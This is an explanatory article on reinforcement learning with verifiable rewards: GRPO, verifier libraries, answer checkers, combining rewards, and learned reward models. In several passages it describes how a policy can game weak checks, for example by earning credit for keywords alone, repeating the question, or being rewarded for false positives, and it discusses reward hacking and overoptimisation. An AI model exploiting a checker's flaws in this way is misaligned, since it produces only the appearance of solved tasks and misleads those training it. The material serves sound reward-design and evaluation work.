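# Open-source verifier libraries and verifiable rewards in reinforcement learning for language models

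## Background: training a language model on a score

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model using a program that checks the model's outputs. The program might compare a final answer with an answer key or run generated code against tests. It returns a number, called the reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. Since early 2025, RLVR has been a standard stage in building models that work through math and programming problems. Open-source libraries package the checks with tasks and tools, so people outside the few companies with the strongest models can train and test models the same way. The best known is verifiers, from the company Prime Intellect.

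Mathematics and code came first because their answers are easy to check. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his online textbook, Nathan Lambert contrasts two prompts. The first is a request to explain opportunity cost in economics. Scoring a response means judging its clarity, completeness and helpfulness, and developers usually do this with a reward model, a neural network that predicts how highly people would rate an output. The second is a request for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A few lines of code can extract the last number from the response and compare it with 77, the correct answer.

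### From a prompt to a change of weights

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one at random according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens drawn gives the probability of the whole output. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs in this way is called a policy. For a prompt x, the policy π assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible output y. The model's weights, usually billions of numbers, determine these probabilities, and training changes the weights.

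Because the sampler draws at random, the same prompt gives different outputs on different tries. One complete attempt at a task, including any use of tools along the way, is a rollout. A single training step then runs as follows:

1. The policy produces several rollouts for each prompt in a batch.
2. A reward function, which is ordinary code, gives each rollout a number.
3. The trainer turns each reward into an advantage, meaning how much better or worse that rollout did than some standard of comparison.
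4. The trainer shifts the weights slightly, so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.

The next step starts from the changed policy, and the loop may run for thousands of steps.

Step 4 is less obvious than it looks. "All tests passed" has no slope: a tiny change in the weights does not change the verdict by a tiny amount, so the verdict alone gives no direction in which to move them. Policy-gradient methods, which go back to an algorithm of 1992 called REINFORCE, take the direction from the policy instead:

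gradient of E[r(y)] = E[ r(y) × gradient of log π(y|x) ]

E is the average over outputs that the policy produces, and r(y) is the reward for output y. The gradient of log π(y|x) is the direction that moves the weights to make y more likely, and the trainer can always compute it. The reward only multiplies this gradient, so the formula is the same however the reward is computed, and one trainer can work with a string comparison, a test suite or a proof checker.

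With rewards of 0 and 1, this version only raises the probability of correct outputs. It works on average, but the estimates are noisy, so trainers subtract a baseline from the reward. The short code example in *Lecture 4*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, uses the mean reward of the batch as the baseline. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage. Training then lowers the probability of rollouts that score below the mean.

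The signal is coarse because a solution several thousand tokens long receives a single score. In the simplest set-up, every token receives the same advantage, so when a solution is correct, training also reinforces any pointless detour in it. Over many rollouts this effect should average out, because detours also appear in failed attempts.

### The objective

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, a report on a family of openly published models, wrote down what RLVR maximises:

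E[ v(x, y) ] − β × KL( π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x) )

Training maximizes the average verifier score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, π_ref. The function v(x, y) equals a fixed number α if the output is correct and 0 otherwise. Lambert and colleagues chose α = 10 after pilot experiments and did not tune it further. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it is the average, over outputs of the current policy π, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability under π and its probability under π_ref. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

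The penalty is there because a policy can improve on the checked tasks while getting worse at other things. As Lambert and colleagues lowered β, the model moved further from its starting point, and its average score over a broad set of tests typically fell. Later recipes have used a much lighter penalty or none. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a coefficient of 0.001 for its main experiment, against 0.05 for the final 8-billion-parameter *Tülu 3* model, though the figures are not strictly comparable because the rewards were on different scales. The DeepSeek-R1 experiment also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The *TRL documentation*, Hugging Face's manual for a widely used open trainer, lists settings for a later algorithm with β at zero.

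### Comparing a rollout with its group

Training compares each rollout's reward with a baseline. If the baseline is the mean over the whole batch, which mixes easy and hard prompts, a correct answer to a trivial question earns as much credit as a correct answer to a difficult one. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, instead trains a second network to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that this network is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and compute, and that it is hard to train when the reward arrives only at the last token.

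*DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper answer, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy attempts each prompt several times, and each attempt's standard of comparison is the other attempts at that prompt. For a group of rollouts with rewards r, the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

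Take eight rollouts for one prompt, of which two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, and their mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, which is 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The two large positive numbers and the six small negative ones add up to zero, as they do in every group. Other splits of the eight give different pushes:

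| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none wrong |

Training strongly pushes up the probability of a lone success on a hard prompt, and pushes down the probability of a lone failure on an easy prompt equally strongly.

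Like PPO, GRPO clips its objective to discourage large changes to the policy. The trainer multiplies each rollout's advantage by the ratio of the rollout's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that produced it. Once this ratio has moved more than a set margin from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further no longer improves the objective. With a margin of 0.2, for example, a rollout with a positive advantage contributes no further gradient from that batch once it has become more than 20% more likely. Open trainers now offer many variants of GRPO, most of which change the margin, the division by the standard deviation, or the way the trainer averages over tokens.

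### Groups that teach nothing

In the first and last rows of the table, all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail. Every reward then equals the mean, so the formula gives zero divided by zero, and trainers set the advantages to zero. This matters in practice because the eight attempts use computing time, but their rewards don't change the weights. Only a drift penalty, if there is one, can still change them.

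The chance that all rollouts in a group succeed or all fail depends on how hard the prompt is for the current policy. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives this chance as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability that one rollout succeeds and G is the group size. With groups of eight, the chance is under 1% for a prompt the policy solves half the time, and 66% for a prompt it solves either 5% or 95% of the time. Larger groups require more compute but lower the 66% to 44% with 16 rollouts and to about 4% with 64, the number *DeepSeekMath* used.

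In a standard GRPO run on MATH, a set of competition problems, with groups of eight, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found groups whose answers all received the same score in 58.77% of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in it. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls GRPO a natural curriculum, because only prompts at the edge of what the policy can do change the weights. That description is right, but the curriculum is wasteful, since GRPO generates all the rollouts for a prompt even when they turn out to be useless for training. Choosing prompts better can reduce the waste, but it can't help with a prompt the policy never solves, because RLVR can make a correct answer more frequent only after the policy has produced one by chance.

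### Where the method came from

Lambert remarks that rewarding a model for correct answers is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning. Researchers applied versions of the idea to language models in 2022 and 2023, in projects such as STaR and TRICE. The present recipe draws on two sources. *DeepSeekMath*, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published GRPO in February 2024 but took its scores from a learned reward model. That November, *Tülu 3* introduced the name RLVR, along with checks for school mathematics, competition mathematics and precise instructions, and trained its models with PPO. Lambert recalls that the team first meant to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". That name would have been too narrow, because a coding task has many correct solutions, which a test can check without a single true answer to compare them with.

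The gains in *Tülu 3* were modest. RLVR was the last of three tuning stages. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 84.3% to 87.6%, but the 70-billion-parameter model's score stayed at 93.5%. OpenAI had by then previewed o1, but the model was proprietary. Lambert counts o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first successful uses of this type of training.

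DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The peer-reviewed paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), showed that reinforcement learning on automatic checks, with no human-written reasoning to imitate, could raise a model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek published the weights and the training method, so other researchers could study a strong reasoning model directly and try the method on their own models.

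DeepSeek did not publish the full training data, but the recipe was simple and looked affordable. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the underlying model. By the end of the year, essentially every major developer had followed R1 with a reasoning model, according to Raschka (2025) in *The State Of LLMs 2025*. Willison (2025) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, describing RLVR as "the de facto new major stage" of training.

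### When the check is wrong

Guo and colleagues attribute their result to hard questions, enough computing power and "a reliable verifier". A verifier determines whether an output is correct, and it can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a correct output that the verifier rejects, as when an online quiz has 1/2 in its answer key and marks 0.5 as wrong. A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, as when a spelling checker passes "I will meat you at noon" because every word is in the dictionary.

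Either mistake changes the advantages. If the verifier wrongly accepts one of the six failures in the group of eight above, the group appears to have three successes. The accepted failure's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, so training makes that wrong output more likely. If the verifier instead rejects one of the two correct rollouts, that rollout's advantage drops from +1.73 to −0.38, and training makes the correct output less likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

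## How a verifiable reward function is written

Errors like these come from ordinary code, often only a few lines long. Prime Intellect's *Tasksets*, part of the current documentation of the verifiers library, teaches the method with addition questions such as "What is 7 + 7?". The function that does the scoring, `exact_match`, has a single line of code in its body:

```python
return float(trace.last_reply == str(self.data.answer))
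```

The trace is the record of the rollout, `last_reply` is the model's final message, and `self.data.answer` holds the reference answer, here 14. The comparison returns true or false, and `float` converts that to 1.0 or 0.0.

This function accepts only the reply "14". "7 + 7 = 14" earns 0, and so does "14." with a full stop. The question doesn't ask for a bare number, so a chat model that answers in a sentence would lose the reward. A more forgiving function extracts the final answer from the text, normalises it (converts different ways of writing the same answer to one form), compares it with the reference, and returns a number. The addition function does only the last two steps.

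The second version in the documentation compares numbers instead of characters. It first computes how far the reply is from the reference answer:

```python
error = abs(float(trace.last_reply) - self.data.answer)
```

The reward is 1.0 if this error is no larger than a tolerance (zero by default) and 0.0 otherwise.

Python's `float` reads the reply as a number, so "14." and "14.0" now pass even with the tolerance at zero. "7 + 7 = 14" still fails, but now because `float` raises an error that this code doesn't catch. Whoever writes the function has to decide what reward to give when it crashes. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the verifiers for 418 kinds of puzzle, and gave a reward of 0 whenever a verifier crashed.

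### Five replies to one question

Take the question "What is 1/2 + 1/4?", with 3/4 in the answer key, and three ways of checking a reply:

- The string match removes spaces at either end and compares the characters with "3/4".
- The numeric match reads the whole reply with `float`, counts an error as a rejection, and accepts anything within 0.0001 of 0.75.
- The symbolic match looks for a mathematical expression in the reply, takes the last one if there are several, converts it into an object that the algebra program SymPy can handle, and tests whether it equals 3/4.

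| Reply | String match | Numeric match | Symbolic match |
|---|---|---|---|
| `3/4` | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| `0.75` | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| `\boxed{\frac{3}{4}}` | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| `75%` | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| `3/4 or maybe 1/2` | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The first four replies all have the right value, but the string match accepts only one of them and the numeric match accepts only a different one. Small changes would let each check accept more of them. Python's `Fraction` type reads both "3/4" and "0.75", so replacing `float` with it would let the numeric match accept both. The third reply uses LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and puts the answer in a box, a format many prompts specify. A string match that extracts the contents of the box and rewrites `\frac{3}{4}` as 3/4 would accept it.

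Replacing an exact string match with a check that the reply contains the answer key can let through wrong or hedged answers. If the key is "3/4", the check would accept both "13/4" and "3/4 or maybe 1/2". Prime Intellect's *Environments*, a guide to the older, now deprecated version of the library, uses this kind of check in its first example.

The symbolic match does best here, but it can still make mistakes. It rejects the hedged reply only because the wrong guess comes last, so "1/2 or maybe 3/4" would pass. It also accepts the question copied back as the answer, because SymPy calculates that 1/2 + 1/4 equals 3/4. It accepts "75%" because a rule converts percentages to decimals. The same rule would make it reject a correct "75%" if the question asked for a percentage and the answer key was 75, unless the code handled that case.

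### Math-Verify and other answer checkers

The rules in the last column of the table come from Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, an open library for checking mathematical answers. Its extraction step runs search patterns from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern matches several times, it tries the last match first, and it keeps the first candidate that converts to SymPy. Normalisation then strips units ("10 cm" becomes 10), repairs broken LaTeX ("frac13" becomes 1/3) and reduces "x = 1" to 1. The comparison step runs the tests that need the least compute first. It checks whether the two expressions match as strings, then in structure, then numerically to a set precision, and finally whether their difference simplifies to zero. Sets, intervals, matrices and inequalities each have their own rules.

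Each normalisation rule discards some information. If a rule turns "10 cm" into 10, it presumably does the same to "10 m", so the check no longer covers the unit. That may be fine for testing a finished model, where the aim is to credit any answer a person would accept. For training, Hugging Face recommends stricter settings that do not repair malformed operators, so that the model has to write valid LaTeX to earn the reward.

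The library also deliberately treats the key and the reply differently. It accepts the interval (1, 2) as a reply when the key is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but rejects the inequality when the key is the interval. Otherwise, as in the previous example, a model asked to solve an inequality could earn the reward by repeating the inequality it was given.

Most checkers in training code are simpler. The one in *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) takes the boxed answer, or the last number in the text if there is no box, and uses SymPy to test whether it equals the correct answer. The test is limited to five seconds because simplifying an awkward expression can take very long. If time runs out, the code compares strings instead. The reference checker in *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tries an exact string match, then a numeric match with a relative tolerance of one in ten thousand, then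 SymPy. A relative tolerance suits measurements better than counts. For example, if the correct answer to a counting problem is 123,456, this checker also accepts 123,450.

Skywork's developers compared five checkers before training their family of open reasoning models. They examined all five by hand on a small set of problems, dropped two, and ran the other three on rollouts. According to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), two of these had higher rates of both false positives and false negatives than the third. The team chose a combination that parses the reply with Math-Verify, compares strings with the key, and runs Math-Verify's full comparison only if the strings differ.

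The report also mentions that Math-Verify's behaviour changed between versions while the team was working. The package page, *HuggingFace library for verifying mathematical answers* (Kydlíček, 2025), lists 17 releases between January 2025 and January 2026. *Where the Verifier Fails* also pins the version of a parsing component, because results differ between versions. In TorchRL, a reinforcement learning library from PyTorch, the reward for competition mathematics uses Math-Verify if it is installed and a plain string comparison if not. Two people can therefore run the same training script on the same data and compute different rewards. Reproducing a result requires the checker's exact version and settings as well as the answer key.

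### What each kind of check certifies

Answer matching checks only whether the final answer equals the key, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct derivation. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess succeeds a quarter of the time.

A verifier can check some replies without a stored answer. He et al. point out that solving a Sudoku can be hard, but checking a filled grid is easy because code only has to test the rules, and any valid solution passes. In another of their puzzles, the model has to find the path with the lowest total through a grid of numbers. The verifier computes the lowest total and compares it with the number in the reply. A match shows that the total is right, but not that the model found a path.

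**Unit tests** run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. The code checker in *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* runs each program in a sandbox (an isolated process) and allows ten seconds per test. Passing shows only that the program works on the tested inputs, so a program that fails on an empty list will pass if no test contains one. For this reason, the benchmark used in that paper has two sets of tests, and the result is measured on a hidden set that is not used in training. A reward function can also score tests that a model writes. In *MAS-OPD* (2026), which trains a team of models, one model writes tests, and its score is the share of them that a known correct solution passes.

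**Formal proof checkers** give the strongest guarantee. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, the policy writes a proof and a small core program verifies that every step follows from the axioms. The reward function still has to reject proofs that add their own axioms or contain `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts with only a warning. Lean checks the proof only against the formal statement, so if someone translated the original problem badly, for instance with contradictory assumptions, a valid proof may not solve the original problem.

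**Instruction constraints** are requirements that code can check by counting, such as a maximum length or a list of words to include. The older *Environments* guide has a function that returns the share of required keywords in a reply, ignoring capitalization. It checks only that the words are present, so a reply containing nothing but the keywords gets full marks. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026), a method for automatically generating sets of small checks, includes one that compares the final number in a reply with the results stated shortly before it. This check needs no answer key, but it tests only whether the reply is internally consistent.

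**Games** already have rules for scoring. OpenEnv's *Rubrics*, a tutorial for an open library of environments, scores a chess game as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The rules of chess determine who won, so there is little room for error, but a win shows only that the policy was better than this opponent in this game.

**Final-state checks** suit agents that act through tools. NVIDIA's *resources server* documentation describes how tools may change a database during a rollout and how the verifier can inspect the database afterwards. Suppose an agent has to cancel a customer's order. The verifier looks up the order and ignores what the agent wrote about it, so an agent that only claims success gets no reward. But if the verifier checks only that order, an agent that cancelled every order in the shop would pass too. A careful check also compares the rest of the database with its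 expected state.

### Adding scores together

Many reward functions combine several checks. The usual way is a weighted sum,

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where each f is the score from one check and each w is its weight. The most common addition to a correctness check is a format check, because the code can only extract an answer that is in the expected place. With a weight of 1 for correctness and 0.1 for format, a correct reply in the right format scores 1.1, a correct reply in the wrong format 1.0, a wrong but well-formatted reply 0.1, and a reply that fails both checks 0. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the answer term dominate, as it does here, and warns that too much weight on format can teach a model to fill in a template.

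A reward term with a small weight can still have a large effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes the scale of the differences between them. Suppose all eight rollouts for a hard prompt are wrong and four of them have the right format. The rewards are four 0.1s and four 0s, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Training then reinforces the right format as strongly as it would reinforce correct answers if four of the eight were correct. On an easy prompt, suppose all eight are correct and one has the wrong format. That rollout's advantage is −2.65, the same as for a single wrong answer among seven correct ones. *GDEPO* (2026) proves in general that a correct output can receive a negative advantage once other terms enter the reward.

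An influential early example put far more weight on format. On 25 January 2025, within days of R1's release, Will Brown published a single-file script that trains a small model on GSM8K word problems with GRPO. He later developed its ideas into the verifiers library. The script, which Brown (2025), in *Granular Format Rewards for Eliciting Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Small Language Models*, describes in its citation note, asks the model to put its reasoning in one tagged block and its answer in another. Five functions score the reply, and the trainer adds up the results:

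- 2.0 if the text in the answer block equals the key
- 0.5 if that text consists only of digits
- 0.5 if the blocks follow the requested layout exactly, line breaks included
- 0.5 if the blocks are there in roughly the right layout
- up to 0.5 for the individual tags, at 0.125 each, with a small deduction for text after the last one

For a problem whose answer is 1000, the code gives these totals:

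| Reply | Correctness | Digits | Layout and tags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect layout, answer `1000` | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| `1000` with no tags at all | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Perfect layout, answer `900` | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Perfect layout, answer `1,000` | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| `The answer is 1000.` with no tags | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong answer in the third row scores higher than two correct ones. The reply in the fourth row fails because the script removes commas from the answer key but not from the reply. The reply in the last row has no answer block, so the code compares the whole sentence with the key.

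The format rewards were generous because a small model that has never seen the tags will rarely get everything right at once, and a reward for a single tag gives it something to learn from in the first steps. One commenter who trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with the script measured 73.24% on GSM8K, almost exactly the published score for the untrained model, and found that the gain was mainly in following the format. The weight given to format rewards may explain this result, though it comes from one informal run.

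Even this short code had bugs. In an early version, the layout patterns could not match a reasoning block that ran over several lines, while the tag function rewarded line breaks. Brown fixed this after a reader noticed it. The tag function still mishandles a reply that stops right after the closing answer tag, with no final line break. It treats the entire reply as text after the tag and deducts 0.001 per character, so a 400-character reply loses 0.4. This penalty on length seems unintended.

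### Making one score depend on another

Adding up the scores from separate checks can also hide which check failed. NVIDIA's *Multi-Reward Verification* gives an example where the model should call a weather tool for San Francisco and earns one point each for the right call, valid arguments, and a single call without extra text. A response that makes the right call but adds a sentence of prose scores 2, as does a clean call for the wrong city, so GRPO treats them the same.

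Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that changing the weights is an unreliable remedy when one objective is much easier than another. The model often optimized the easy reward regardless of its weight. They had better results when they counted the easy reward only once the hard one had reached a threshold. In the weather example, a call would then earn points for format only if it named the right city.

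He et al. multiply a format score of 0 or 1 by an answer score of 0 or 1 instead of adding them. OpenEnv provides a component called a gate, which returns zero when a score falls below a threshold. In its coding example, the reward is 0.7 times the share of tests passed plus 0.3 times a style score. A program that passes no tests but has a perfect style score would earn 0.3 without a gate, but earns nothing if a gate requires it to pass at least half the tests. Gates also save computing time because the code can skip slow checks once a fast one has failed.

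A strict gate or product makes the reward sparser. If the policy cannot yet produce the format, the product is zero for every rollout and the group provides no learning signal. He and colleagues avoided this by starting from a model that already followed instructions, so that training would not spend time on formatting. For such a model, a strict gate or product seems the better choice. An additive format reward makes more sense for a model that still has to learn the format, ideally with a weight that drops to zero once it has.

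### Partial credit

The same trade-off arises within a single check. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) describes the conventional reward for code as 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, and examines the share of tests passed as an alternative. *RefineRL* (2026) uses the share of tests passed before the first failure, squared to put more weight on the later tests. *MAS-OPD* gives 0.1 for a program that builds, 0.1 for one that runs, and up to 0.8 for the share of tests passed. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives 0.2 for valid syntax, rising to 0.4 if the program runs without an error and 0.6 if it prints any output, and the tests decide the remaining 0.4.

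These rules disagree widely about the same program. Consider one that fails only the sixth of ten tests, and another that runs and prints something but passes none:

| Reward | Fails only the sixth test | Prints something, passes none |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Share of tests passed | 0.90 | 0 |
| *RefineRL*, share before first failure | 0.50 | 0 |
| *RefineRL*, squared | 0.25 | 0 |
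| *MAS-OPD* | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| *SecureCodeRL* | 0.96 | 0.60 |

Partial credit helps most on hard problems, where all-or-nothing scoring gives every rollout a zero. But the group comparison distorts partial scores. If seven programs pass no tests and the eighth passes one test in ten, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a complete solution would have received in its place. Training then strongly reinforces a program that fails 90% of the tests. This may still be useful if passing one test is a step towards passing them all, but it does harm if that test covers a special case, such as an empty input, that a program can handle without solving the problem.

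Raising the score to a power reduces the reward for near misses. In the alphabet-sort environment, a model sorts names, and the reward is the similarity between its list and the correct one, raised to the fourth power (*Exploring Environments Hub*, 2025). A similarity of 0.8 becomes a reward of 0.41. If four rollouts have similarities of 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0, their mean is 0.65 before the power is applied, so the two near misses are above average and training reinforces them. After the fourth power, the mean is 0.45 and the near misses are below it, so training reinforces only the perfect list.

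### Scoring the end or every step

All the rewards so far score a finished rollout. NVIDIA's *Build Verifiers* describes both this arrangement and one in which the environment returns a score after each step. Step-by-step scores help with long tasks because they can show where an attempt went wrong. They work well when the environment produces new information along the way, as in the puzzle game 2048, where the score changes with the moves. They also need careful design, because if every successful tool call scores 0.1, twenty pointless calls score more than a solved task with a reward of 1.

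Some reward code derives each step's reward from the final score without evaluating the step itself. OpenEnv has a component that multiplies the final score by a discount factor once for each remaining step. With a factor of 0.9, the moves in a five-move win receive 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. A blunder near the end therefore gets more credit than an excellent opening move.

A program can check the final answer of a mathematical argument written in prose, but usually not the steps before it. Scoring those steps generally takes another model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a reward for the quality of intermediate steps may favour steps that are plausible but false. Lean can check every step if the policy writes the whole argument in Lean.

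## How checks differ from learned reward models, judges and rubrics

Many tasks people give language models have no answer key or test suite. No short program can check whether a condolence letter is tactful or a summary leaves out the main point. Developers score such outputs with another model, either a reward model trained on comparisons or a general language model acting as a judge. These models can score far more tasks than programmatic checks can, but a policy can more easily raise its score without getting better at the task.

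### How a reward model is made

The raw material is pairs of outputs for the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. Developers take a language model and add an output layer that returns a single number, r, for each response. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for ranking competitors from the results of their matches, turns two of these numbers into a prediction:

probability that a person prefers A to B = sigmoid( r(A) − r(B) )

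The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the loss

−log sigmoid( r(better) − r(worse) )

If the two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Pairs scored in the wrong order therefore have the most influence on the weights.

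The reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. The model can therefore rank responses, but no particular score means that a response is correct.

Language models, rather than people, now rank some of the response pairs used to train reward models. For the helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1*, an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times. The two responses appeared in random order, because language models can favour whichever comes first or second. DeepSeek averaged the verdicts and kept only pairs with a clear winner. It also kept the winners and losers similar in length, so that the reward model would not just learn to prefer long answers. This left 66,000 pairs.

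Once the reward model is finished, training runs as in RLVR. The policy produces rollouts, the reward model scores them, and the trainer makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

### Overoptimisation

A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy trained against it for long enough learns to exploit its errors. Measuring this with human rankings would be expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. Its scores were treated as true quality, and it ranked 100,000 pairs of outputs. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these rankings and then trained a policy against each of them.

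The smaller model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. By this formula, the gold score peaks where log d = α/β − 1. It is back at its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance, so further training leaves the policy worse than it was at the beginning.

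Random error in the reward model can't easily explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the learned score were true quality plus independent noise, then under fairly mild assumptions, selecting for a higher score would still raise quality, though part of the gain in score would be noise. The fall suggests that the reward model's errors get worse in the regions that training moves the policy into. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A penalty for drifting from the starting policy only had the same effect as stopping early, since the gold score at any given distance from that policy was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this last result may depend on their settings.

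*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and looked at the amount of preference data. Its results fit a curve in the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That quantity rises by only about 40% when the number of comparisons goes from 600 to 300,000.

DeepSeek saw overoptimisation while developing R1. As training against the helpfulness model continued, the learned reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. This limited use seems to have helped. Over that stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, and its Codeforces rating also rose. But a language model grades AlpacaEval, so part of the AlpacaEval gain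 may come from preferences that the grader shares with the reward model.

### Checks and reward models side by side

DeepSeek gives two reasons for using only rule-based rewards on reasoning tasks. It had observed that learned reward models are open to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the pipeline. Reward hacking is part of why retraining is needed, since a reward model must be retrained once the policy exploits its weak spots. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) adds that preference rewards were feasible in the last stage of R1's training only because the earlier stages had already made its reasoning solid.

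| | Programmatic check | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A key, tests or rules for every prompt | Thousands of ranked pairs, collected in advance |
| Range of tasks | Results that code can test | Any text |
| Cost per score | Usually very low, higher for large test suites | One pass through a large network |
| Explanation | Anyone can read the code and see which test failed | A single number |
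| Typical failure | The same mistake every time a case the code doesn't cover comes up | Errors that grow as outputs move away from the training pairs |

A learned reward model can take far more compute to run than a check. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model has the same architecture as R1, with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, while comparing two strings takes almost no compute. But large test suites take time to run, and DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the evaluations were too slow.

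The main advantage of a trained reward model is that it can score responses to prompts nobody has labelled, whereas an answer key covers only one prompt. DeepSeek names writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build, and calls scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks an open problem.

### Judges that compare with a reference

The smallest change to a programmatic check is to keep the answer key and replace the comparison code with a language model. The model gets the question, the key and the reply, and decides whether the reply is correct. It can accept "three quarters" for 3/4 without a hand-written rule for numbers spelled out in words.

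Prime Intellect recommends such an LLM judge when a reward depends on meaning. The example in its documentation looks like this, slightly shortened:

```python
class CorrectnessJudge(vf.Judge[bool]):
    prompt = "..."  # question, key and reply, then a yes/no question

    def parse(self, response):
        return "yes" in response.text
```

A reward function calls this judge and converts its verdict to 1.0 or 0.0. The function has the same `@vf.reward` label as the exact-match function for addition, so a trainer receives the same kind of number from both. Despite the library's name, an environment built with verifiers may contain no programmatic check.

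Ordinary code still has to parse the judge's verdict, and that code can introduce errors. Python's string comparison is case-sensitive, so the example counts a verdict of "Yes" as a rejection.

Some judges give marks instead of a yes or no, which leads to many ties. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a tie rate of 27% with standard judging on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The paper's method instead averages all the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Suppose a judge gives each of two responses an 18 with probability 0.6, and with probability 0.4 gives the first a 12 and the second a 19. The most likely mark is 18 for both, but the averages are 15.6 and 18.4.

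With this method, the judge picked the successful attempt over the failed one in 77.5% of pairs, compared with 73.1% when it used a single score token. Using the method as a reward for GRPO on MATH problems made training about 1.1 times as sample-efficient. Finer scores give GRPO fewer groups of tied responses, but if eight responses are equally good and their scores differ only by the judge's noise, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges that noise into full-sized advantages.

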